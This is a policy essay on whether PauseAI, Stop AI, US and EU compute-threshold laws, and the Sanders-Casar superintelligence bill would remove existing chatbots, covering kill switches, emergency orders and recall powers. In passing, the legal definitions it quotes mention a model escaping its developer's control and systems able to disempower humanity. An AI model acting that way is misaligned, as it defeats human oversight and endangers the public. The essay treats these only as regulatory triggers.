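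Even if PauseAI's proposal let existing chatbots stay on sale, it might make them harder to fix. PauseAI notes that a ceiling on training "could also include the process of fine-tuning", and any further training of GPT-6 Astra is literally training of a system above the ceiling. If the ceiling covered such training, OpenAI would have to guarantee the model's safety before correcting a fault in it, while the uncorrected version stayed on sale. The 2023 letter avoided this problem by asking labs to improve the systems they had, but PauseAI's treaty has no such provision.

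### PauseAI's wording in 2026

PauseAI's recent statements still mostly concern building new models. da Rui and Fournes, in *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*, describe the group's public demand as a pause on "advanced general-purpose AI development". The treaty they hope for would include a worldwide moratorium on training the most capable systems and a permanent body to enforce it.

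They argue that a movement needs "one clear, defensible demand" and cannot rally behind a set of carefully qualified policies, which helps to explain why the proposal is vague about existing chatbots. PauseAI usually leaves policy writing to organizations such as ControlAI and MIRI. This is a reasonable division of labor for a campaign, but it means that someone else would have to write the exemptions that matter most to users.

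An April 2026 version of PauseAI's proposal adds a veto that would let a large enough coalition of countries block any deployment of a safe superhuman AI system, including details such as the system's instructions or the values its developers give it. Companies often change their chatbots' instructions, so such a veto could affect a product long after launch. But it would apply only to superhuman systems, and whether any current chatbot counts as one would depend on the definition.

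PauseAI also has a plan that does not need a treaty. Its *Theory of Change* notes that Nvidia designs virtually all the chips used for training, TSMC makes them, and ASML supplies the machines that TSMC needs. The group argues that if any one of these companies stopped, the whole industry would pause. Like the data center moratorium, this would leave existing chatbots running but limit their growth.

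PauseAI US, a separate American organization with its own leadership, demands a pause on "frontier AI development until it is safe to proceed", which again concerns new models. In September 2024, PauseAI US (2024) referred readers to PauseAI's proposal for concrete steps, so at that time it shared that proposal's gap on models already released.

### Other protest groups, and the demand to destroy existing models

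Many people who want to slow AI down are content to keep existing models. The writer Robin Sloan, who supported a march to stop AI, wrote that it "isn't a call to outlaw language models". Sloan argued that businesses and researchers would need decades to absorb the current models even if development stopped at once. In May 2026, more than 60 allies of President Trump, including Steve Bannon, urged him to test and approve the most powerful models before release, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), which would delay launches but not withdraw models already released.

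Stop AI is the exception. It wants governments to shut down all work on general-purpose AI, disband the companies devoted to it and destroy every existing general-purpose model. It counts any model that matches or exceeds GPT-4 as general-purpose, which would include the leading models in ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. As a first step, it wants any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP destroyed immediately. Under these rules, a company could not store its old models and bring them back later.

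Stop AI expects better training methods to make the 10^25 limit obsolete and proposes a limit of 10^12 FLOP as a precaution. Training Llama 3.1 405B took about 38 trillion times as much computation. At an estimated six operations per parameter per token, a tiny model with a million parameters would reach the limit after about 167,000 tokens, roughly the length of one long novel. The limit would rule out every chatbot and many ordinary programs that use neural networks.

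The number may rest on a confusion between speed and total computation. Stop AI compares it with IBM's Watson, which won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011 and ran at 80 trillion operations per second. But the proposed limit covers all the operations used in training, and Watson could have performed that many in about an eightieth of a second. Stop AI accepts that a sudden ban could cause "infrastructure collapse", so it would phase out systems above the lower limit slowly, though it says it would still prefer a quick ban.

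Stop AI's other demands would also rule out chatbots. It wants to ban all AI-generated text, images, audio and video, and a chatbot generates text whatever the size of its model.

The group's shorter statements sound milder. In a press release for a July 2025 protest, Stop AI (2025) demanded "the shutdown of OpenAI" and a permanent ban on developing artificial general intelligence, which it described as AI smarter than humans. Closing OpenAI would end ChatGPT unless another company took it over, but would not by itself affect Claude or Gemini. By January 2026, Stop AI's pinned social media message called only for a permanent global ban on developing superintelligence.

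## Do compute-threshold laws take any existing model off the market?

No compute-threshold law now in force takes a chatbot off the market just because its model used too much computation in training. Developers of models above the threshold have extra duties in California and the EU, and will in New York from January 1, 2027. They mostly have to publish safety plans, test their models and report accidents, and the models can stay on sale while they do so.

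Some existing and proposed laws give officials the power to stop a particular model or company. The European Commission can have a model withdrawn. In the US, the Hawley-Blumenthal bill would bar companies that refuse federal testing from offering their largest models. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July 2026 by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model in an emergency. It grew out of their broader Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a discussion draft from June, according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026).

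| Law or bill | Threshold (FLOP) | Main duties | Binds from | Models already released | Strongest sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order of 2023 (revoked) | 10^26 | Report training runs and test results | October 2023 to January 2025 | Stay | No power to withdraw a model |
| California SB 1047 (vetoed) | 10^26, and over $100 million in training cost | Safety plan; ability to shut the model down | Never | Duties began before training, so mainly new models | Court orders; fines tied to training cost |
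| California SB 53 | 10^26 | Safety framework; reports on new or substantially modified models; incident reports | January 1, 2026 | Stay | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | 10^26 | Much the same as SB 53 | January 1, 2027 | Stay | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | Documentation, testing, risk reduction, incident reports | August 2, 2025 | Have until August 2, 2027 to comply | Withdrawal or recall; 3% of world turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
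| Hawley-Blumenthal bill (S. 2938) | 10^26 | Take part in federal testing; hand over materials on request | Enactment | No exemption | Ban on deployment; at least $1 million a day |
| Great American AI Act (draft) | 10^26 | Safety framework, reports on new models, outside audits | Not yet introduced as a whole | Stay | $1 million a day; court orders |
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | 10^26 | As in the draft, plus yearly registration | Mostly one year after enactment | Stay if the developer registers | Emergency suspension; $10 million a day; prison |

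The EU's line is a tenth of the American one, so it covers more of the models in use today.

### The revoked order and the vetoed bill

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 introduced the 10^26 threshold into US policy. Companies training a model above it had to tell the government about the training run, how they protected the weights, and the results of their safety tests. Officials could not use the order to withdraw a model. President Trump revoked it on January 20, 2025.

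California's SB 1047 was much stricter. An early version, California Legislature's *SB1047 California Artificial Intelligence* (2024), would have created a Frontier Model Division within the state's Department of Technology. Developers whose models didn't qualify for an exemption would have had to certify their compliance to the division every year, under penalty of perjury. Lawmakers later dropped the division but kept what became known as the "kill switch" requirement. Before training a covered model, a developer had to be able to carry out a "full shutdown".

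A full shutdown meant stopping a model's training and turning off the finished model and all models derived from it, as long as the developer controlled them. People using a chatbot that runs in the company's data centers would lose the service completely. But the bill only required the company to be capable of a full shutdown, and the company's own safety plan would have described when it would carry one out. The definition did not cover copies of an open-weight model on other people's computers. The bill also required operators of large computing clusters to have a way to cut off customers who were training or running models on their machines.

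Another clause in SB 1047 posed a greater threat to products already on sale. It would have barred developers from offering a covered model to the public if there was an unreasonable risk that the model would cause or enable critical harm, such as mass casualties. A model could have passed that test at launch and failed it a year later, when someone discovered a new way to misuse it. The clause was unlikely to affect ChatGPT's users in 2024, since no model then seemed to be above 10^26. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29 of that year, objecting that a rule based on size and cost could miss smaller models that were just as dangerous.

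### What California and New York now require

Exactly a year after the veto, Newsom signed SB 53, a narrower law by the same senator, Scott Wiener. Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act* notes that the final law leaves out the kill switch and outside audits included in earlier proposals.

The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (SB 53, 2025) requires a developer to publish a report when it deploys a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an old one. The developer can publish the report on launch day and doesn't need anyone's approval. A model that was on sale before January 1, 2026 needs no report unless it has been substantially modified since.

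SB 53 still applies in part to older models above 10^26. Developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must publish a safety framework that describes how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, including those from their existing frontier models. They must also report critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) lists whistleblower protection among the other duties. An old model could therefore create legal problems for its developer, but the state could not order the company to stop offering it.

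The penalty is a fine, which only the state's attorney general can seek, as Morrison Foerster's *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation* (2025) explains. Lawmakers cut the maximum from $10 million to $1 million while considering the bill, according to a California Legislature analysis, and limited some kinds of reportable incident to those that actually cause harm.

New York's RAISE Act was softened in a similar way. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have forbidden developers to deploy a frontier model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, much like the clause in SB 1047. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it to follow SB 53 more closely, and the amendments removed that prohibition. Developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with California's usual 15 days,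 but New York, like California, now relies on fines and publicity.

Illinois may be the next state to enact such a law. Its legislature passed SB 315, which IAPP's *A view from DC* describes as similar to the laws in California and New York.

### Companies that refuse federal testing

The Hawley-Blumenthal bill in the U.S. Senate, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, could take an existing chatbot off the market much more easily. It would create a testing program in the Department of Energy. Developers of systems trained with more than 10^26 FLOP would have to take part and, on request, hand over code, training data, model weights and details of how they trained the system. A developer that did not comply could not deploy such a system.

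Whether this covers a chatbot that launched years ago depends on the word "deploy", which the bill defines as to "release, sell, or otherwise provide access to" a system outside the developer's custody. OpenAI still provides access to ChatGPT every day and sells subscriptions every month, so the natural reading is that an existing service counts. The bill has no clause exempting systems already on the market.

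The condition applies to the whole company. A developer may deploy an advanced system only if it "is in compliance" with the duty to participate. If a company took part for its public models but refused to give the government the weights of an unreleased one, it would be out of compliance. On a literal reading, it would then have to stop offering all its models above 10^26, including ones the government had already tested. It could still run a chatbot on smaller models, and its own employees could keep using the large ones, because the ban covers only access outside the company.

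However, the bill would ban a model only as a penalty for its developer not cooperating with testing. The program would test each system for the likelihood of incidents such as loss of control or use as a weapon by an adversary, then give the developer a formal report. The bill sets no minimum score for staying on the market, so even a model with alarming results could stay on sale, at least until Congress acted on them.

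The minimum fine is $1 million a day, or $365 million a year, and there is no maximum. Few companies would pay that just to avoid a test. They might have better reasons to resist handing over weights, which are a developer's most valuable secret and which foreign governments would like to steal. A court fight over the weights could take longer than the government was prepared to wait.

The bill also has no starting date, so developers would have to comply as soon as it was enacted, but the Energy Department would have 90 days to set up the program. Until the program existed, no developer could take part in it. A court would probably not punish anyone for that, but a sentence giving existing systems a few months to enroll would remove the doubt.

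Later steps might be tougher. Within 360 days, the department would have to recommend a permanent oversight system to Congress, covering certification and licensing. The program would also draw up options for preventing or managing superintelligence, some as drastic as nationalization. Requiring developers to have a license to keep a model running could affect existing chatbots far more than the tests would. But Congress would have to pass another law first, and the testing program itself would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

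LegisLetter's *S. 2938* (2025) lists no action on the bill after its referral to the Senate Commerce Committee on the day it was introduced. The idea also appears in a large draft bill from the office of Sen. Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican. One part of that draft has the same headings as the main sections of the Hawley-Blumenthal bill, including an obligation to participate and an "advanced artificial intelligence evaluation program".

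### When does an update make an old model new?

Obernolte and Trahan's draft *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) uses two similar terms. A "material modification" is a significant change to a company's safety framework, so the term doesn't cover retraining a chatbot. A "substantial modification" is a significant change in how a company deploys a model that makes a new assessment of catastrophic risk necessary. The draft's examples are adding a feature, releasing the weights and letting customers fine-tune the model.

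Many ordinary updates would fall outside this definition. If OpenAI connected ChatGPT to another file-storage service, the new feature would hardly require a new look at catastrophic risk. Giving the model control of a user's computer might require one. The FRONTIER Act keeps almost the same definition and gives a new Under Secretary of Commerce 180 days to write criteria for applying it.

If a change counted as substantial, the developer would have to publish a report before or when it released the new version, as in California. The old version could stay online while the company wrote the report. A company in a hurry might leave out a feature to avoid the work, but users would still have the existing service.

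Updates can also push a model over the threshold of 10^26 FLOP, because both federal texts, like SB 53, add later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to the original training run. A model trained with 7 × 10^25 FLOP would become a frontier model, with all the duties that follow, after more than 3 × 10^25 FLOP of further training. Meta would have to add more than 6.2 × 10^25 FLOP to Llama 3.1 405B, over one and a half times the compute of the original run. Few companies would put that much further training into an old model rather than start on a new one.

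Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), the Under Secretary would review the threshold at least every two years and could raise it by regulation, but not lower it. Only Congress could lower it to cover older and smaller chatbots, as Anthropic's suggested threshold of 10^25 would. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill is more flexible because the Energy Secretary could propose any new definition, though it would take effect only after Congress approved it by joint resolution.

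### Registration under the FRONTIER Act

One clause of the FRONTIER Act covers even models that have not changed. Starting a year after enactment, a large developer could not "develop, deploy, or operate a frontier model" unless it had a current disclosure statement on file and had paid a fee. "Operate" clearly includes running an old chatbot.

The statement lists the company's name, addresses, main owners and three contacts, and the company renews it every year. The government would not evaluate the model before accepting the statement. A developer counts as large if, over the previous three years, it had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development, and a company of that size can certainly provide this information.

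A company that failed to file the statement would owe $10,000 a day, or $3.65 million a year. The attorney general could also ask a court to enforce the section. In theory, the court could order the company to stop operating its models, but the obvious way to comply with the section would be to file the statement, which might take an afternoon.

More demanding checks would apply to "very large" developers, those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years. They would have to hire a licensed outside organization to assess their safety measures and report at least every six months. In these reports, the assessors would take users into account by asking whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risks.

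An unfavorable report would not take a model off the market. The assessors would recommend corrections, the developer would have 14 days to describe what it was doing about them, and the assessors would then give an opinion on whether that was enough. They could also refer breaches of the rules to the attorney general. They would have to send the matter to the Secretary of Commerce only if they found an imminent catastrophic risk. That referral would be due within 72 hours and could lead to an emergency order.

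### How an emergency order could stop a chatbot

These orders, the strongest sanction in any of the American texts, would let the Secretary suspend or restrict a frontier model's development, deployment or internal use. The *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office lists no such power in the June draft, so the sponsors seem to have added it before introducing the FRONTIER Act in July.

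The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that the model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must be of a certain kind, such as help with a biological weapon, a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or a model escaping its developer's control. The danger must also be present or impending. A chatbot that gave bad medical advice would not qualify, however many people used it.

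The procedure would be fast:

1. The Secretary makes a preliminary determination and issues a provisional order. The developer normally gets a warning and a chance to fix the problem first, but the Secretary can skip this if there is no time.
2. The order takes effect as soon as the developer receives it, and lasts for up to 45 days.
3. The developer has 10 days to ask for a hearing. The Secretary must hold it and decide within 30 days of the request.
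4. The Secretary can then issue a final order, based on a written finding, for 90 days.
5. Each renewal lasts up to 90 days more and needs a new finding based on the facts at that time.

A model could be unavailable for up to 135 days before any renewal, and the bill does not limit the number of renewals. *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) also describes the two stages, in which a provisional order requires a preliminary determination and a final order requires a written finding. A developer could not challenge a provisional order in court until a final order replaced it, except on constitutional grounds, so users could lose a model for six weeks before a judge reviewed the reasons.

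The Secretary could limit an order to certain users, purposes or means of access, or make it depend on whether particular safeguards are in place. For example, if the danger came from skilled hackers using a model through the developer interface, the Secretary could close that interface to new customers and leave the chat window alone. I expect most orders would start this way, because cutting off hundreds of millions of people is politically hard and the bill allows milder restrictions.

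The company's options for a replacement would depend partly on when it had made its other models. An order would automatically cover versions made by fine-tuning, compressing or merging the suspended model, and any model the developer later trained in substantial part on the suspended model's outputs. But it would not automatically cover a small distilled model finished before the order arrived, so the app could switch to that. Anyone who violated an order could face a civil penalty of $10 million a day, and willful violators could go to prison for up to ten years.

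The bill would also reduce the government's power by making emergency orders the only way for any federal official, including the president, to limit a developer's frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Users could therefore expect written reasons and eventual court review, which an improvised White House order might not provide.

### Federal preemption

Congress has not yet passed a statute that preempts, or overrides, state laws on frontier AI, so SB 53 remains in force and the RAISE Act is on course to take effect in January.

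Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes federal attempts to override state AI laws. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge these laws in court, and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for certain broadband funds. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". In July the Federal Trade Commission sought comments on a policy statement under which federal rules would override a law like Colorado's AI Act where the two conflicted. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, argues that neither the president nor the FTC has the authority to override state laws.

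Congress does have that authority, and the most disputed part of the June draft would have used it to block state laws on AI model development for three years. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft the best federal frontier safety framework yet proposed but judged it harmful overall as written, because it preempted state laws so broadly. The Future of Privacy Forum, in *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, considered the frontier model rules the most important part for many developers. A safety group complained that the plan did too little against the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

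The narrower FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for transparency about catastrophic risk, outside auditing and incident reporting. SB 53 and the RAISE Act already cover these subjects, but the bill doesn't explain whether "new" means newer than the federal law or additional to it. In November Trahan published a summary that instead calls for "floor preemption", which would let states keep any law more protective than the federal one.

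Overriding the state laws would make little difference to someone who only wants to keep using a chatbot, because those laws don't remove existing models. But users could lose information, such as reports on how a company tested the model they rely on. The FRONTIER Act would replace much of that information with federal reports and add the emergency power that the states lack.

None of these bills is close to becoming law. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows the FRONTIER Act pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that none of those eleven bills had reached the House floor by mid-September. Unfinished bills expire when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and their sponsors would then have to reintroduce them in a House with a Democratic majority.

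### The EU's extra time for older models

The EU's AI Act is the only law in force that combines a compute threshold with a power to withdraw models. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if training it took more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer can contest this by showing that its model is an exception. The Commission can also classify a model below that threshold as posing systemic risk because of its abilities or reach, so a very popular chatbot might be covered even if its model took less compute to train.

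Every general-purpose model needs technical documentation, a copyright policy and a public summary of its training data, with some exemptions for open-source models. Models with systemic risk also need testing, measures to reduce the risks, good cybersecurity and reports of serious incidents. None of this requires approval before launch.

These duties began on August 2, 2025. Article 111 gives developers of models that were already on the market until August 2, 2027 to comply. GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro qualify. GPT-5 came out on August 7, 2025, so it does not get the extra time.

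This grandfathering only postpones the duties. An old model that a company still offers in the EU in August 2027 must comply like any other. The Commission softened this requirement in its July 2025 guidelines. A company need not retrain an old model, or make it unlearn something, where that is impossible. It can also leave gaps in the account of its training data if the information is missing or would be disproportionately hard to recover, as long as it discloses the gaps and explains them. Without these allowances, some older models might have had no lawful way to stay on the EU market.

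Amendments have not shortened the period. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that the Commission proposed in November 2025, was mainly meant to delay the rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as screening job applicants. It left the August 2027 date for older general-purpose models unchanged.

Under the guidelines, when a company updates its own model, everything after the large pre-training run counts as part of the same model's life, whether it happens before or after launch. On that reading, OpenAI could fine-tune a model from early 2025 repeatedly without losing the extra time. A model built on a new pre-training run would be a new model, whatever its name. Outsiders often can't tell whether a version with a slightly higher number comes from a new pre-training run, so they can't tell whether it legally counts as a new model.

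A different rule applies when one company changes another's model. The company making the change becomes responsible as a developer if it uses more than a third of the compute that went into the original. For Llama 3.1 405B, that would be about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, enough to train it on another 5.2 trillion tokens. A shop that fine-tunes the model on a few thousand customer emails would use far less. Its duties would cover the modification, and Meta would still be responsible for the original.

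### The Commission's recall power

Article 93 of the Act allows the Commission to ask a developer to comply with its duties, to reduce a risk, or to "restrict the making available on the market, withdraw or recall the model". Withdrawing a product normally means that it stops reaching new customers, while recalling it means that existing customers lose it too. If a model running in a data center were recalled, nobody in the EU could use it. The company could switch its chatbot app to another model, and users outside Europe need not be affected.

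The Commission "requests" these measures, but it can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for refusing. For a company with $10 billion in yearly sales, the fine could reach $300 million. Under the Act, the measures should be necessary and appropriate, and the Commission can first hold a "structured dialogue" in which the developer offers binding promises instead. If a filter or a change to the app dealt with the danger, a recall would be hard to justify.

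The extra time probably doesn't fully protect older models from a recall. Article 111 postpones the developer's obligations but doesn't mention the Commission's powers. Before August 2027, the Commission could hardly recall GPT-4o over missing paperwork that wasn't due yet. It would have a stronger case if the model posed a serious danger to the public, because Article 93 allows it to act on risk as well as on broken rules. Article 93 also doesn't limit recalls to models above 10^25 FLOP.

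The Commission has had this power for only four months, since its enforcement powers over general-purpose models began on August 2, 2026. It is not known to have used the power against any chatbot's model. The power would also do little about open-weight models that people have already downloaded.

### Would companies withdraw models to avoid the cost?

A law can make some models not worth keeping even if it leaves them all legal, which is the best objection to the claim that disclosure rules are harmless to users. Suppose a company has an old model that only a few thousand customers still use. Under the FRONTIER Act, the company's safety framework must cover that model, an outside auditor must check each year that the company follows the framework, and the company must keep the audit reports for as long as the model is deployed and for five years afterward. The company will consider whether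 it would be cheaper to turn the model off.

Liability gives companies another reason to withdraw old models, which usually have weaker safeguards than their successors. A published risk assessment may help a plaintiff show that the company knew about a danger. The FRONTIER Act would protect licensed assessors, but not developers, from most lawsuits over catastrophic harm.

Most compliance costs fall on the company and hardly change with the number of models, since a developer writes one safety framework and hires one auditor. The thresholds also exclude small firms from the most expensive duties. A developer in the FRONTIER Act's top tier spends an average of at least $3.3 billion a year on AI development. Even if compliance cost it $100 million a year, a figure I deliberately set high, that would be at most about 3% of its development budget. A developer would be unlikely to withdraw a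 profitable chatbot to save that amount.

The EU's duties apply regardless of revenue, so the objection is stronger there. A university group or a nonprofit that gave away a model above 10^25 FLOP would have all the systemic-risk duties and no income from the model to pay for them. Few such groups can afford to train one, but a company that has stopped earning money from an open-weight model might be in much the same position.

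Experience so far mostly supports the reply. SB 53 has been in force for eleven months, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google still offer their chatbots in California and have released new models there. The same companies signed the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models in 2025. Meta refused to sign, citing legal uncertainty, but kept its assistant available to European users. When Colorado passed a broader AI law, which had no compute threshold, Elon Musk's company xAI sued, as Broadband Breakfast reports. The state replaced the law with a milder one before any court ruled.

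There is better evidence that regulation keeps new models out. In July 2024 Meta announced that it would not release its upcoming multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, in the EU because of what it called the unpredictable regulatory environment. It mainly objected to data protection law and its limits on training with Europeans' posts. The text-only Llama models remained available to European users.

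It is hard to know how many old models companies have already retired because of compliance costs. Companies regularly retire models to free up chips and staff, and they have no reason to say so when a regulation made them do it sooner. The months before August 2027 should give a better idea, because that is the deadline for companies to bring any model released before August 2025 into line with the Act or stop offering it in the EU. If a group of older models disappears from Europe that summer but stays available in the US, the Act will be the most likely reason.

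## Would a ban on superintelligence reach chatbots already on sale?

The Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute launched in October 2025, would not affect existing chatbots, but Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar's Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act might. Its pause on advanced AI would probably let today's chatbots keep running, but companies would later need a federal charter to sell their larger models. The bill would also ban certain dangerous traits, and on a literal reading, most chatbots already have at least one of them.

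### The 2025 Statement

The signatories of the one-sentence Statement "call for a prohibition on the development of superintelligence", to last until most scientists agree that developers will keep it safe and under control, and until the public strongly supports going ahead. The institute's announcement, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), defined superintelligence as AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks.

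To meet that definition, a model would have to program better than the best engineer in the world, not just better than most engineers, and also outperform the best people in most other kinds of mental work.

The signatories did not mention deployment, use or products already on sale. Read literally, their sentence would let a company keep selling a superintelligent model it had finished before the ban began. They are unlikely to have wanted that, since one of them, the former National Security Council official Jon Wolfsthal, said that such technology "must not be unleashed" until its makers know it cannot escape human control. They probably thought of superintelligence as something nobody had built yet, so they saw no existing product to exempt.

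Hardin also wrote favorably of "controllable AI tools" that solve specific problems in health, energy and education. A general chatbot doesn't fit that description well. ChatGPT answers health questions and helps with homework, but OpenAI did not design it for either. The actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt, another signatory, complained about AI that imitates humans and turns people into "slop junkies", which seems to describe products people have now. But these remarks are about the kind of AI that companies should build, and none appears in the sentence that people signed.

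Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who signed the Statement, said it was not "a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. That understates the text, which uses the word "prohibition", though it also sets conditions for lifting it. In a US poll that the institute published at the same time, 64% of people said that nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe and controllable, a view that is compatible with using ChatGPT every day.

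### How the bill's definition changed in three weeks

No court could enforce the Statement as written. Sanders and Casar needed to define superintelligence because their bill carries prison sentences, and they have published at least two definitions.

When Sanders and Casar announced their bill on September 3, 2026, they defined superintelligence as a system whose abilities "match or exceed human cognitive performance" across a broad range of domains or tasks. The text they unveiled on September 23 narrowed the definition. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) describes it as covering systems that beat human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), which contains MIRI's draft treaty, uses the term for AI that is smarter than humans at all cognitive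 tasks.

| Definition | Whom the AI must beat | At how many tasks | Is a tie enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 Statement | All humans | Most | No |
| MIRI's paper | Humans | All | No |
| Sanders-Casar, September 3 | Humans | A broad range | Yes |
| Sanders-Casar, September 23 | Humans | Most | No |

The change between the two versions of the bill could decide whether a model is legal. Suppose a regulator tests a model against professionals in 20 fields, from tax law to chemistry, and it beats them in eight, ties in four and loses in eight. The September 3 definition bans the model because it matches or exceeds the professionals in 12 fields, which is surely a broad range, but the September 23 definition allows it because it beats them in only eight, which is not most.

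The sponsors have not explained which humans they mean. The same model might beat average adults, most of whom know little about tax law or chemistry, in all 20 fields, and both definitions would then ban it. But it might not beat the best person in any field. The result also depends on how the regulator divides the fields. Today's models would count as much closer to superintelligence if the regulator divided mathematics into ten fields and treated all practical judgment as one than if it did the opposite.

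The September 3 definition also covered any system that "can easily be modified" to reach the same level. Customers can give a model web access, let it reason for longer or run many copies at once, and its developer can fine-tune it cheaply. A regulator would therefore have to judge a chatbot by the most capable system that someone could easily build from it. For an open-weight model, the regulator would also have to consider changes the developer never intended. Reports on the September 23 text don't mention the phrase "can easily be modified."

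Politicians have used the word in other ways. Sanders described superintelligence on X as a mind "smarter than any human" that can operate independently beyond human control, which is narrower than either definition in the bill. Roll Call reported that President Trump has said he would call AI in general "superintelligence" because the word "artificial" makes it sound fake. A ban on superintelligence in Trump's sense would cover every chatbot, so the definition matters more to users than the bill's title.

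### Would GPT-6 Astra count?

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on the day Sanders announced the bill. According to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said the model could be powerful enough to qualify as artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that matches human ability across most kinds of mental work. The September 3 definition of superintelligence only requires a system to match people, so it makes superintelligence almost the same as AGI. If Brockman was right, the bill as first announced would have banned Astra.

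The September 23 definition leaves some room between AGI and superintelligence, but how much depends on what Brockman meant. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. A model that met this standard would come very close to beating human performance in most domains or tasks. OpenAI would find it awkward to tell investors it had built AGI and then tell a court it had not built superintelligence. Still, an executive's remark on launch day is weak evidence of what a model can do.

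In a July memo to state legislators, the North Dakota Legislative Council (2026) wrote that experts disagree on whether anyone has achieved AGI, but that nobody has developed superintelligence. In the blog post *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Ganglani (2026) also argues that no current model meets the bill's definition. One reason Ganglani gives is that the best language model still fails at tasks a competent intern can handle. This would be a good argument under MIRI's definition, which requires superiority at everything, but it is weaker under the bill's, because a system can beat people in most fields and still fail at simple tasks in others.

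A model can also count as superintelligence under a separate test, regardless of how it compares with people. In the September 3 summary, this test covered systems able to "plan and execute the disempowerment of humanity", including by overthrowing or undermining the US government. The September 23 version also covers systems able to destroy humanity, according to Stan.

This test seems unlikely to cover a narrow model that can design a pathogen but is not generally intelligent, although Ganglani thinks it could. The system must be able to carry out the plan as well as make it, and a terrorist who got a recipe from a model would still have to carry it out. An administration might be tempted to apply the vaguer word "undermining" to a chatbot that helped people write propaganda. But in the summary, undermining the government matters only as a way of disempowering humanity, and propaganda alone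 would hardly do that.

### The pause above 10^25 FLOP

Even if no current model is superintelligent, most of the leading ones would count as "advanced". Stan reports that the sponsors' section-by-section summary sets that threshold at 10^25 training operations, and that the pause would begin immediately. The EU uses the same threshold, so a pause on "the most advanced" systems would probably cover even GPT-4, as well as GPT-6 Astra.

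The word "development" protects current users, because a company that uses a finished model to answer questions is not developing it in the ordinary sense of the word. Bernie Sanders's Senate office said the pause applies to "advanced AI development" in its September 3 press release, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*. The Associated Press described it the same way in a September 23 report, which Fortune published as *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026). Sanders objected to letting companies "make these products even more advanced", which implies that the existing products would stay.

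It is less clear whether OpenAI would be allowed to repair Astra, as is also the case under PauseAI's treaty. If further training counts as development, OpenAI could change the app around Astra, for example by adding a filter, but could not retrain the model until the pause ended.

Companies could also keep training models below the threshold. If the compute needed for a given result keeps falling about sixfold a year, as Ho and colleagues estimated, then in a year a company could match a model that takes 6 × 10^25 FLOP to train today while staying within the limit. A long pause would therefore slow the improvement of chatbots without stopping it, as long as new models had none of the traits the bill bans separately.

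The pause would last until the new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules, which could take years. Congress created the Department of Homeland Security in November 2002, and it took over most of its agencies the following March, but those agencies already had staff and rules. The AI department would start with neither. Few government departments are ever fully staffed. A president could also prolong the pause by leaving posts empty, or end it early by declaring the department complete before it was.

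### Charters and approvals after the pause

For someone who only wants to keep an existing chatbot, the end of the pause could be riskier than the beginning. From then on, according to Stan, a company that builds or sells advanced AI would need a charter from the new department, which is official permission to operate, like the charters American banks need. OpenAI sells ChatGPT subscriptions whether the models behind them are new or old, so the charter requirement would cover services that the pause had not affected.

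As in the Hawley-Blumenthal bill, the condition would apply to the whole company. If the department refused a charter, the company would have to stop selling every model above 10^25 FLOP, though it could presumably still run its chatbot on smaller ones.

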